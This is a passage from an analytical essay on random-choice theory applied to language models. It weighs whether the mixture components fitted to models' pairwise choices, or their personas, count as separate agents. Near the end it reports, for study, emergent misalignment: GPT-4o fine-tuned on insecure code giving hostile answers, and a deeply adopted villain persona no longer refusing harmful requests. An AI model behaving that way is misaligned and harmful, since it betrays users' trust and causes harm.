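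Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) use a similar condition for unrelated decisions in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*. A rideshare driver who prefers short, less lucrative trips in the morning may also prefer them in the afternoon. But the probability that the driver takes a particular morning trip should be the same whether we analyse that decision alone or together with the afternoon one.

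Marginality is not enough to show that the choices come from fixed preferences. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which one person chooses from {w, x} or {y, z} and another from {a, b} or {c, d}. For each combination of menus, only two pairs of answers occur, each half the time:

| First person's menu | Second person's menu is {a, b} | Second person's menu is {c, d} |
|---|---|---|
| {w, x} | w with a, or x with b | w with c, or x with d |
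| {y, z} | y with a, or z with b | y with d, or z with c |

Every option gets half the choices from its menu, whatever the other person's menu is, so marginality holds. Suppose some hidden factor, like the season, determines in advance what each person would pick from each menu. Whenever the first person would pick y, the second would pick a. Then the first would also pick w, so the second would pick c. But the table pairs y with d, which is a contradiction.

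No set of fixed choices can satisfy all four cells of the table, so the probabilities of the pairings in the four cells can add up to at most 3. In the example they add up to 4, and for two people who toss separate coins they add up to 2. Physicists call this kind of limit a Bell inequality and use it to test whether the behaviour of distant particles could follow from properties fixed in advance. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) covers the general problem, with any finite number of people and menus.

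The ambiguity that Fishburn found explains when marginality is not enough. Chambers and colleagues prove that if only one lottery over rankings fits the separate choices of at least one of the two people, marginality and a joint version of Falmagne's test together guarantee a lottery over pairs of rankings. This uniqueness condition always holds if one of the two people chooses among only three options.

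They also show that marginality is much more restrictive if the pairs of answers follow Luce's rule, with one weight for each pair. Each pair's weight must then be the product of a weight for the first answer and a weight for the second, which makes the two answers independent. So under this rule, if the answers tend to go together at all, one influences the other.

### Recovering the lottery from joint answers

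The joint version of a Block–Marschak polynomial adds options to both menus and changes sign with each added option. For two questions about a, b and c, the probability that the ranking is abc both times is

p(b, b | {b, c}, {b, c}) − p(b, b | {a, b, c}, {b, c}) − p(b, b | {b, c}, {a, b, c}) + p(b, b | {a, b, c}, {a, b, c}).

The chooser who passed Falmagne's test with three options drew the ranking abc with probability 0.3. If the ranking lasts, the four terms are 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the result is 0.3. With a new draw for each question, they are 0.36, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.09, and the result is 0.09. Adding the results for all six rankings gives the probability of getting the same ranking twice, which is 1 if the ranking lasts and 0.2 with a new draw for each question. A chooser who keeps the old ranking half the time and otherwise draws a new one would get 0.6, so joint data can also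 measure partial persistence.

*Dynamic Random Choice* (Li 2022) studies a model in which the ranking may change from one question to the next. It proves that when every question concerns three options, at most one lottery over sequences of rankings fits the joint data from all combinations of menus. To predict an answer, we discard the sequences that earlier answers rule out and use the rest. If the ranking drawn from lottery 1 lasts, the chooser is at first equally likely to pick c or d, but once they have picked a over b, only abcd remains and they are certain to pick c.

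For larger sets of options, Li gives an exact test similar to McFadden and Richter's axiom. It uses lists of bets on whole series of answers, and the experimenter may take either side of each bet. The test requires that any list that never loses money, whatever the sequence of rankings, has an expected payout of at least zero.

Joint data can also identify a lottery when choice probabilities cannot. If one ranking lasts through an episode in which the chooser compares every pair of options, the answers reveal the whole ranking. The share of episodes that reveal a given ranking then estimates its probability. Eighteen watches make 153 pairs, but an experimenter who picks each question based on earlier answers needs at most 59 questions. The experimenter places one watch at a time, asking the chooser to compare it first with the middle watch in the ranking so far, then with the middle watch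 of the half where it belongs, and so on. Lin reports that Dutta, Masatlioglu and Mu's *Binary choice paths and random utility* (2026) proves an identification result of this kind for data they call *random binary choice paths*.

When we know more about the preferences, a few joint answers may be enough to identify their distribution. Under weighted expected utility, choice probabilities for gambles with three prizes identify this distribution only if everyone agrees which prizes are better. *Random Non-Expected Utility* shows that without this agreement, the joint answers to three pairs of gambles still identify the distribution.

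### The dispute over people's repeated choices

Psychologists have argued over whether a person's answers are independent draws, a dispute that began with a test of lotteries over rankings. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, introduce these lotteries with the example of a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. Offered each pair of places 30 times, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so each day has its own ranking and her choices overall seem circular.

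Regenwetter and colleagues used this model to reconsider a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. Tversky showed people every pair of five gambles 20 times, with other choices in between, and argued that some participants systematically preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. He tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which the adviser also violates even though she has a ranking at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested the triangle inequalities, which, for five options, hold exactly when a lottery over rankings fits. They reviewed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. In the data sets they analysed, violations were no more common than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance.

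Their test uses only the share of choices for each pair and assumes that the answers are independent. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that the same shares can come from very different choosers. One of his hypothetical examples compares two people who each answer the three questions about a, b and c in 100 blocks, with each question appearing once per block:

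| Answers within a block | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a, b, c | 33 blocks | 0 |
| Ranking c, a, b | 33 blocks | 0 |
| Ranking b, c, a | 34 blocks | 0 |
| Cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a | 0 | 66 blocks |
| Reverse cycle | 0 | 34 blocks |
| **Total choices of a over b** | 66 | 66 |
| **Total choices of b over c** | 67 | 66 |
| **Total choices of c over a** | 67 | 66 |

The first person has a ranking in every block and the second never does, yet their totals are almost the same, and both sets of totals satisfy the triangle inequality. The difference is visible only in the answers within each block. We can't tell from Tversky's data which kind of person he studied, because nobody kept the data in a form that allows this analysis.

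Birnbaum prefers a *true-and-error model*. In it, a person's preferences stay fixed within a block but may change between blocks, and each answer may also contain an independent error. The preferences may be cyclic. If each question appears twice in a block, we can estimate the errors from the cases in which the two answers differ. Suppose a person truly prefers a safe gamble in a share p of the blocks and makes an error with probability e. The person then picks the safe gamble both times with probability

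p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

and gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if someone picks the safe gamble twice in 52 percent of blocks, the risky one twice in 16 percent, and one of each in 32 percent, then e is 0.2 and p is 0.8. Overall, this person picks the safe gamble 68 percent of the time. Someone who made independent choices with that probability would give different answers in 44 percent of blocks, not 32.

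Another of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples shows how much it can matter to analyze whole blocks. In 200 blocks, a person chooses a over b 79.5 percent of the time, b over c 60 percent and c over a 59.5 percent. These shares sum to 1.99, just below the limit of 2, so a lottery over rankings fits them. But 71 of the blocks contain the cycle (a over b, b over c and c over a), while the best-fitting model with independent choices predicts 55. Across all eight possible patterns of answers, that model has a chi-squared misfit of 26.7, well above the 13.3 needed for significance at the 1 percent level. The true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if the person truly has the cycle in 66 percent of blocks and the ranking a, c, b in the rest, with error rates of about 20 percent. It fits badly if only rankings are allowed.

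Birnbaum reports that the available data from real people fit independent errors better than independent choices. He published further tests in 2012. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that he had created two new statistics without working out how they vary from sample to sample, so nobody knew how often they would reject independence when it was true. He had cited a test with known properties but hadn't used it. Cha and colleagues also report that his results don't replicate within participants.

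Later simulations by Birnbaum's side favoured the true-and-error model. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* reports that tests of the triangle inequality and of weak stochastic transitivity failed to identify whether the simulated choosers had rankings, while true-and-error analysis succeeded. But the simulated choosers followed a version of the true-and-error model, so the simulations don't show whether people follow it too.

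Both sides agree that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak. Their disagreement matters here because independent choices show no sign of a lasting ranking, so the answers within a block would add no information about the lottery beyond the shares. If Birnbaum is right, people's blocks of answers can reveal which rankings they hold and how often.

### Why separate conversations can't show a lasting ranking

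With fresh-context sampling, nothing passes from one conversation to the next, so a language model's answers are independent and the probability of a pair of answers is the product of their choice probabilities. If a model's choice probabilities matched Fishburn's example, each of the four pairs would have probability 1/4, whichever lottery over rankings we used to describe those choice probabilities.

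Matching answers from separate queries cannot show that any ranking lasted beyond a single answer, however many answers there are. This would have been true even if a lottery over rankings had fitted the millions of watch choices.

Independence can fail for technical reasons. A provider may update the model halfway through an experiment, so that answers from the same week are correlated. Some services store notes about earlier conversations and add them to new ones. Software can also create a lasting ranking by reusing random numbers. If it adds the same Gumbel noise to an option's score every time, and the scores don't change from prompt to prompt, the options will be in the same order for every question. That ranking comes from the random number generator, and a new random seed will usually change it.

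### When the second answer follows the first

Answers within one conversation can be correlated because the network computes the second from text that includes the first. Suppose a language model picks a or b with equal probability. When it then chooses from {c, d}, it picks c 90 percent of the time after a and 10 percent of the time after b. The pairs a–c and b–d therefore each have a probability of 45 percent, and the other two pairs each have 5 percent. A lottery that draws one ranking and keeps it for both answers gives the same result if it draws abcd and badc with a probability of 45 percent each, and abdc and bacd with 5 percent each.

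But if the prompt is always the same and the answers are single words, all conversations are identical until the first answer appears, so the model can't have drawn a ranking before then. It produces the pattern by drawing the first answer and then adjusting the probabilities for the second. Li's rule for predicting the next answer uses the same calculation, so we can't use joint choice data to tell this process from a ranking drawn at the start.

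Checking marginality can detect some kinds of influence. The first answer can't depend on a question that the prompt hasn't yet mentioned, so only the second needs checking. If the model chooses c 50 percent of the time in a fresh conversation but 70 percent after a question about {a, b}, the first exchange has influenced the second answer. But in the example above, the model chooses c 50 percent of the time either way, because the increase after a and the decrease after b cancel. The model passes the check even though its second answer depends heavily on the first.

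Some agreement between answers has nothing to do with preferences. If a model tends to repeat the number of the option it picked last time, then after picking a in one question it will tend to pick c in the next if both are listed first. Shuffling the order separately for each question removes this pattern from the average. Repeating a question is less useful with a model than with people. Researchers put other questions in between to make people less likely to remember their first answer, but a model can still copy its first answer as long as that answer remains in the text it receives.

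### Replacing an answer

An experimenter who controls the text of a conversation can change a language model's first answer from a to b before asking about {c, d}, which an interviewer cannot do with a person. The designs below are proposals, and their predictions are based on how language models generate text, not on experiments.

When the prompt is fixed and each answer is one word, a conversation edited to make b the first answer is identical to one in which the model picked b itself. The probabilities for the second answer must therefore be the same. Replacing an answer is informative only if other text in the conversation might already have determined the ranking.

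Suppose the model first writes a paragraph about what it values in a watch, and then picks a. The experimenter leaves the paragraph alone, changes a to b, and asks about {c, d}. If preferences go together as in lottery 1, the possible explanations make these predictions:

| What determines the second answer | After the original answer, a | After the replacement, b |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer | c | d |
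| A ranking settled by the paragraph | c | c |
| A new draw for each question | c or d | c or d |

Real results may fall in between. Suppose c gets 90 percent after paragraphs that lead to a, 10 percent after paragraphs that lead to b, and 70 percent when the experimenter changes a to b. Replacing the answer then accounts for 20 of the 80 points between the two kinds of conversation, and the unchanged paragraph accounts for the other 60.

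An answer that contradicts the paragraph may also look like a mistake, and the model may respond to the contradiction instead of to b. The experimenter can estimate this effect by making the replacement in two sets of conversations, one with paragraphs that clearly favour a and one with paragraphs that hardly favour either option. Some systems remove the reasoning before an answer from the conversation before the next question, so the reasoning can carry a ranking forward only through the answer it led to.

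### Asking both questions from the same starting point

An experimenter can also keep the two answers from influencing each other. After the model has written its paragraph, the experimenter copies the conversation and asks about {a, b} in one copy and {c, d} in another, so neither copy contains the other question or its answer. With 100 different paragraphs, and 20 copies per question for each paragraph, this takes 4,000 answers.

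If the model picks a and c in nearly every copy of half the paragraphs, and b and d in nearly every copy of the rest, the paragraph determines both preferences, and the preferences are correlated as in lottery 1. If every paragraph instead leads to an even split on both questions, the overall choice probabilities are the same, but the paragraph determines neither preference.

For a randomly selected paragraph t, the joint probability is

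P(a and c) = the average over t of P(a | t) · P(c | t).

Suppose half the paragraphs give a and c probabilities of 0.9 each, and the other half give them 0.1 each. The average of the products is 0.41, but it would be 0.25 if the answers were independent across paragraphs. The paragraph is like the season in the snow boots example, because it affects both answers although neither affects the other. Marginality holds automatically here, since changing the menu in one copy can't change the answer in another.

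Agreement between two answers doesn't show that a paragraph determines a ranking. It might determine a cycle instead, as in the blocks of Birnbaum's second person. The experimenter should ask about the other pairs and the larger menus in further copies, and check whether one ranking predicts nearly all the answers that follow the same paragraph. If the answers still vary, we can apply Falmagne's test to the choice probabilities for each paragraph separately, since pooling the paragraphs could hide violations.

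## When fitted components count as several agents

Another way to count agents is to fit a statistical model to choices and count its components. Chawla and colleagues recorded how often seven open-weight language models picked each item in thousands of pairs, and modeled the choices as a mixture of several noisy score lists. The mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single list did, which the researchers take as support for their "parliament of thoughts". The better predictions are a solid result, but a fitted list is a set of numbers, and showing that an agent corresponds to it takes further evidence.

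### Four tasks and seven models

Each model compared all 1,225 pairs within each of four sets of 50 items. It had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more inhabitants, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The people come from the Moral Machine, an experiment on how self-driving cars should behave, and they differ in traits such as age, profession and whether they are crossing the road legally. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, using four versions of the prompt and both orders of the items. They labelled the items with random letters so that a habit of picking one letter wouldn't favour any item.

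The researchers first measured how far each group of three items falls short of strong stochastic transitivity. In the lottery over Lisbon, Oslo and Prague, for example, the shortfall is 30 points. Because sampling error alone produces some shortfalls, they fitted a rising curve that predicts each choice from the gap between two items' average win rates. They then generated 1,000 artificial data sets from the curve and compared the average shortfall in these with the average in the real data.

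The real shortfall was larger than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine. GPT-OSS produced a cycle in which it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

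The curve doesn't cover every fixed-score noise model. It uses average win rates in place of the scores, which Chawla and colleagues justify with an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. But no fixed-score model has a true cycle, with any shape of noise, so the evidence against a single noisy list is strong, at least for GPT-OSS.

### What the mixtures contain

The mixture combines up to five score lists, or components. For each comparison, it draws component k with probability π_k. With probability α_k the component tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry rule. It therefore picks item i over item j with probability

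α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · exp(θ_ik) / (exp(θ_ik) + exp(θ_jk)),

where θ_ik is the score of item i in component k. The researchers included the coin toss because language models sometimes declare, when they face a hard dilemma, that they are picking at random.

A component with a tiny weight shouldn't count as much as one with a large weight, so the researchers report an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). It equals 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. These are the results:

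| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit in which the computer's search did not settle down properly.

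Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to people's answers from the Moral Machine. They found three components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, which gives an effective number of components of 2.57. The largest component protects children and pregnant women. The next protects doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's single list resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The human components look like recognisable moral views, and the answers come from many different people.

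The researchers tested prediction by hiding all the answers for one fifth of the pairs, fitting the models to the rest, and repeating this until every pair had been hidden once. The mixture matched or beat a single list in most cases, even when the single list also had a coin toss. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. They are good evidence that the extra lists capture something real. A five-component mixture has 254 free parameters and a single list has 49, but extra parameters that only fitted noise would not have improved predictions for the hidden pairs.

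The gains were small or absent on jokes and cities, even though the table gives five of the seven models an effective number of components above 1.6 on jokes, and four of them one above 2 on cities. So a mixture can contain several components that do little to improve its predictions. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to the models having close to one component there, which the table contradicts for many of them.

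### Why the number of components is hard to interpret

The fitted mixture and each of its components are lotteries over rankings. Each component's noise gives a positive probability to all of the roughly 3 × 10^64 rankings of the 50 items. The researchers count at most five agents because they treat variation within a list as noise and variation between lists as a difference in preferences.

That division is partly arbitrary. A chooser who follows the ranking a, b, c 60 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin will pick the higher-ranked option in any pair 80 percent of the time. Two people who never make mistakes would produce the same choice probabilities for every pair if one had the ranking a, b, c and answered 80 percent of the questions, and the other had the reverse ranking and answered the rest. Yet the effective number of components would rise from 1 to 1.65.

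Offering all three options at once would distinguish these cases. If the lone chooser replaced the coin with a random draw among the three, they would sometimes pick b, whereas neither of the two people ever would. But the study used only pairs, so for data like these the fit has to rely on the researchers' prior assumptions about how common coin tosses and extra components are.

A chooser with one list of average scores can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if the noise in those scores is correlated. Suppose a and b are nearly alike, c is very different, and their average scores are 0.30, 0.25 and 0. The noise is normal and rises and falls almost together in a and b, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.03. The difference between either of their scores and c's has a standard deviation of 1. This chooser picks a over b 95 percent of the time,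 b over c 60 percent and a over c 62 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 95 percent for the last pair.

The Moral Machine items could easily produce this pattern, because some of them differ only in whether the same kind of person is crossing legally. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from several components. Their other main caveat is that nobody has validated the components independently, for example by examining the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

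The researchers tested their procedure on artificial data from mixtures with one, two, three or five components. It recovered the smaller mixtures well unless coin tosses far outweighed the preferences. With five components, the scores of low-weight components became unreliable, and the procedure underestimated the coin tosses. Recovery was worse still when the lists resembled one another. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 components on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3's 4.86 on cities are in this difficult range and close to the maximum the researchers allowed. The numbers might have been higher with a limit of ten. The artificial data also came from the mixture model itself, so we can't tell from them how many components the procedure would find in answers from a single chooser with correlated noise.

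A low effective number doesn't mean that the answers are consistent, either. On half-lives, OLMo 3 exceeds the expected shortfall by 7.7 points, one of the largest figures in the study, yet its effective number is 1.00. A single list can't violate strong stochastic transitivity, even with a coin toss, so the fit doesn't explain the violations. The same is true of seven other model-task combinations.

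A component need not be a set of values, as questions of fact show most clearly. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Among the components fitted to DeepSeek-R1's answers, two with a combined weight of 41 percent rank it third, and the one with the largest weight ranks it 41st. This disagreement is not evidence that part of the model favours Denver. Chawla and colleagues call such cases "structured confusion" and reserve "plural values" for jokes and moral dilemmas. The distinction is sensible, but it comes from what we know about the topics, since the mathematics is the same for both.

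The procedure also uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, and ignores anything else a researcher could record about each answer. It draws a new component for every comparison, so no component lasts for two answers. It also pools the four prompts, two of which give the model a role, such as professional comedian, so some components may reflect the prompts. The separate transitivity tests for each prompt show that pooling can't explain all the violations, but they don't show how many components each prompt would need.

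### One member decides alone

Even if the components are members of a group, "parliament" is a misleading name for it. In Chawla and colleagues' formula, a single component determines each answer, although they write that the model's decisions resemble voting. Economists call this procedure *random dictatorship*. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, uses the term for a lottery over rankings in which each ranking's probability is the share of voters who hold it.

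Voting can lead to very different choices from a random dictator's. Suppose 40 percent of a group rank the options a, c, b from best to worst, another 35 percent rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 25 percent rank them c, a, b. A random dictator picks a, b and c with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. In majority votes between pairs, c beats a by 60 to 40 and b by 65 to 35, so a parliament that voted this way would choose c every time.

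Bargaining can also lead to a choice that a random dictator would never make. Suppose one member values a at 10 and b at 0, the other values b at 10 and a at 0, and both value c at 9. A coin toss between a and b is worth only 5 on average to each of them, so they would agree on c.

How a group decides affects whether its choices fit a lottery over rankings. Choices made by random dictatorship always fit, but choices made by voting may not. In Condorcet's paradox, with equal factions for abc, bca and cab, the majority always picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. The probabilities of these three choices add up to 3, but a lottery over rankings allows at most 2.

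Sprumont describes a gentler rule, the *proportional Borda rule*, under which an option's probability is proportional to its average support against the other options on the menu. Even when all voters agree, this rule can violate regularity, because adding an option to the menu can raise the probability of another. If every voter ranks a first, b second and c third, the rule never picks b from {a, b}, but it picks b a third of the time from {a, b, c}, because every voter prefers b to c.

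The answers in the watch experiment fitted no lottery over rankings. This rules out a random dictator drawn from fixed rankings, but not a group that votes or bargains. Even if a mixture like that of Chawla and colleagues fits perfectly, we have no reason to suppose that its components deliberate together.

### What would make a component more than a list of scores

Claiming that the fitted components are several agents adds something to the win counts if it predicts data they don't already contain, such as choices from larger menus. Sprumont points out that different populations can have the same choice frequencies on every pair and still differ on a menu of three, so a mixture fitted to pairs could easily get the larger menu wrong. If it predicted choices from many larger menus correctly, the components would look less like a mere summary of the pairs.

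The mixture would also have to outperform equally flexible models of a single chooser. Chawla and colleagues compared it only with Bradley–Terry lists, although they mention that the literature also explains cycles by correlated noise and by choosers who compare options on several dimensions. Reusens and colleagues, by contrast, treated all the variation in their hotel-booking data as noise. Comparing the two approaches' predictions for the same hidden menus would show which works better.

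Much of the other evidence concerns *personas*, the characters that a language model takes on. An experimenter can ask for a persona in the prompt, and companies train their chatbots to default to a helpful one, often called the Assistant. Personas are the most plausible candidates for agents inside a language model, but no one has yet shown that they correspond to the fitted components.

An agent should last longer than one answer. To test whether a component does, we could copy a conversation and ask a different question in each copy, as the previous section proposed. The evidence on personas is mixed. *PICon* (2026) describes tests in which an interviewer repeated questions to chatbots playing invented people. Most groups of chatbots were about as consistent as human interviewees or more so. But three groups were much less consistent, although their earlier answers were still in the conversation.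 Some of their answers changed drastically, including a birth year that went from 1999 to 1944.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, investigated what makes a persona last. They started from a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. A language model stores internal records of the earlier text in a conversation and uses them to produce each new word. Beckmann and Butlin shifted the records of the model's own earlier replies towards the Assistant without changing the text. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "language model", whereas without the shift it always called itself a "ghost in the machine".

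The experiment shows that a persona can depend on the internal traces of earlier replies as well as on what the words seem to say. Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary, and it involved one model and one conversation. It also concerns persistence within a conversation, so a component inferred from thousands of separate conversations would need some other way to persist.

### Switching a component on and off

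If a component is real, an experimenter should be able to strengthen or suppress it and see the choices change accordingly. Prompts can bring out a persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier correctly identified which of 43 assigned personas had written a given post or comment in 32.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent for random guessing.

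Changes inside the network can have similar effects. The post *Persona vectors* describes an automated method that takes a description of a trait, such as "evil", and finds a pattern of internal activity that controls the trait. Researchers can use the pattern to monitor or change the trait.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that predicted these utilities. On held-out tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities. They then added the direction to the internal activity for one task in a pair and subtracted it for the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, the model picked the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent of the time.

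The researchers found this direction using only the Assistant, but it also worked for other personas. An evil persona's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the direction still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Across six personas, adding or subtracting the direction moved the share of the favoured task from about 5 to about 95 percent on average.

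The network represents a task as better or worse depending on the active persona, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences that all the personas share. This counts against treating the personas as a single agent playing different roles. But they share some of the mechanisms for valuing tasks, so they are not fully separate systems.

How much they share is uncertain. Adding the direction had no comparable effect in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. In that model, a direction learned from the Assistant also predicted essentially nothing about the preferences of a version the researchers had trained to be sadistic, and vice versa. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the internal pattern for a trait such as assertiveness differs between personas.

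None of these experiments changed the weight of a fitted component. Researchers could fit a mixture to a model's ordinary answers, choose one component, and look for a prompt or an internal change that increases its weight. This should move the choice probabilities for every pair towards those predicted by that component's scores, while leaving the other components' scores unchanged. If every attempt changed the scores in all the components at once, the components would probably be a convenient description of a single process.

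### One character in different tasks

We recognise a person by what stays the same across subjects. Chawla and colleagues fitted each task separately, so nothing connects a list of scores for jokes with a list for moral dilemmas. The number of components also varies widely between tasks for the same model. Gemma 4 has one component in three of the tasks and about three on jokes, while OLMo 3 has one on half-lives and almost five on cities. A fixed set of agents could still produce this variation, since people who agree about half-lives may disagree about jokes. But if the same agents answered every task, joint answers to a joke and a dilemma should show it.

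For personas, the best evidence of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. In the original discovery, as Beckmann and Butlin recount it, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. Versions trained on secure code gave no such answers. In later work, training on bad medical advice changed a model's internal activity in much the same direction as training on risky advice about extreme sports.

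Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this by asking what sort of character would write insecure code for someone who hadn't asked for it. A malicious one might, so the training makes a malicious character more likely in every conversation. Their explanation also covers why a model trained on the same code doesn't become broadly malicious if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A helpful character would also write insecure code when asked.

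This is far better evidence for a lasting character than a good fit to one set of pairs. But it comes from changing the network through training, so it doesn't show that an unchanged network switches between a good and a malicious character from one answer to the next.

### Beliefs and plans

An agent's choices depend on what it believes as well as what it wants. A fitted component consists only of a score for each item. Suppose one component gives a high score to protecting a child in a stroller. If the experimenter adds that the stroller is empty, an agent that cares about children should stop protecting it. The scores don't predict this change, because the empty stroller either counts as the same item and keeps its score or counts as a new item whose score is unknown.

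Marks and colleagues argue that a language model represents the beliefs and wishes of the characters it writes about. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. A model can't continue the story sensibly unless it keeps track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. They see the Assistant as another such character, and consider it reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the character even if attributing them to the network would be a mistake.

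There is also some evidence of planning. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as it wrote the second line of a rhyme. An internal pattern for the final word, "rabbit", was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. That looks like a simple plan, though nothing ties it to a particular persona.

Many of the characters that models play seem to have only superficial beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin report a 2026 study by Sturgeon, Africa and Black in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representation of what is true remained largely intact. Emergent misalignment changed that representation more deeply. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a comparison of two ways to elicit the Harry Potter villain Voldemort from a model. An Assistant that merely plays him still refuses harmful requests, but a model that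 has taken on the character more deeply does not.

### For and against counting personas as agents

Beckmann and Butlin think that stable personas have a serious claim to be individuals. By a persona they mean a recurring profile of behaviour that we can understand as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. A whole network has no such profile, because it behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. They cite Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles. In one model, 4 dimensions of internal activity captured 70 percent of the variation between the roles, and in the other two it took 8 and 19. The most important dimension in all three separates Assistant-like roles from roles such as ghosts and demons.

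An older view treats the network as a simulator that can play an enormous range of characters. Beckmann and Butlin trace this view to a 2023 paper by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, among others. The characters come and go with the text, so counting them would be like counting the people an actor could portray. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the Assistant and the evil persona are different because models tend to settle into them and don't easily leave. But they only hypothesize that such regions exist, with only partial evidence for three of them.

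The post *Role playing vs self modelling* draws a related distinction between playing a character and describing oneself. A language model playing John F. Kennedy can't sign a cheque or telephone his wife, as the real Kennedy could, and it would soon notice this if it tried to act on the role. The Assistant's description of itself can be closer to its actual situation, which gives that description a stability the Kennedy role lacks.

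The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that the steps of a model's processing are too loosely connected for any lasting individual to exist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored records of earlier text provide far richer connections than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, the step after the first hundred tokens draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. But these links create a difficulty for Beckmann and Butlin's own proposal, because they run through the whole conversation, including any change of persona. A new persona therefore begins with full access to the old one's internal history, which is more like one person changing character than one person replacing another.

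Even those who accept personas as individuals have to decide how to count them. Suppose a thousand conversations all begin with the Assistant, and in ten of them the model shifts to a persona that claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin consider three ways of counting, and do not choose between them:

| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| One model's activity in one conversation | 1,000 |
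| One persona within one conversation | 1,010 |
| One persona across all of a model's conversations | 2 |

No choice probability could settle which number is right, since all three descriptions cover exactly the same answers.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, a harmless sum and a plan to poison a city's water. It gave the result that led to the harmless task a probability of 88 percent and the other result 1 percent. Before its chatbot training, the network typically gave the two results about equal chances across many such pairs of tasks. The preference therefore shows up even when the Assistant isn't speaking, which suggests that it may not belong to the Assistant alone.

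*R²A* (2026) writes a model's behaviour as a mixture over persona states, with a probability for each state and a probability for each response given that state. Like a lottery over rankings, this formula organises the probabilities but doesn't settle whether the personas are separate agents. The paper notes that selecting and expressing a persona need not happen in separate parts of the network.

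Personas also differ from the components that Chawla and colleagues found. Personas mostly change when the prompt, the conversation or the training changes, whereas the components are supposed to account for different answers to the same question. According to Marks and colleagues, a chatbot's training makes one persona, the Assistant, the usual speaker. DeepSeek-R1's effective number of components on the Moral Machine is 4.89, which requires five components with almost equal weights. If these were personas, the Assistant could give only about a fifth of the answers, unless several components belonged to it.

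Researchers could check for a connection by asking the same model to judge the Moral Machine pairs first as a persona that puts children first, and then as one that defers to social rank. If the choices under each prompt matched a component already fitted to the model's ordinary answers, even on pairs left out of that fit, researchers could use the prompt to produce a counterpart to the component. They could then ask that persona about jokes, give it new information about the people in the road, and see whether its preferences last through a conversation.
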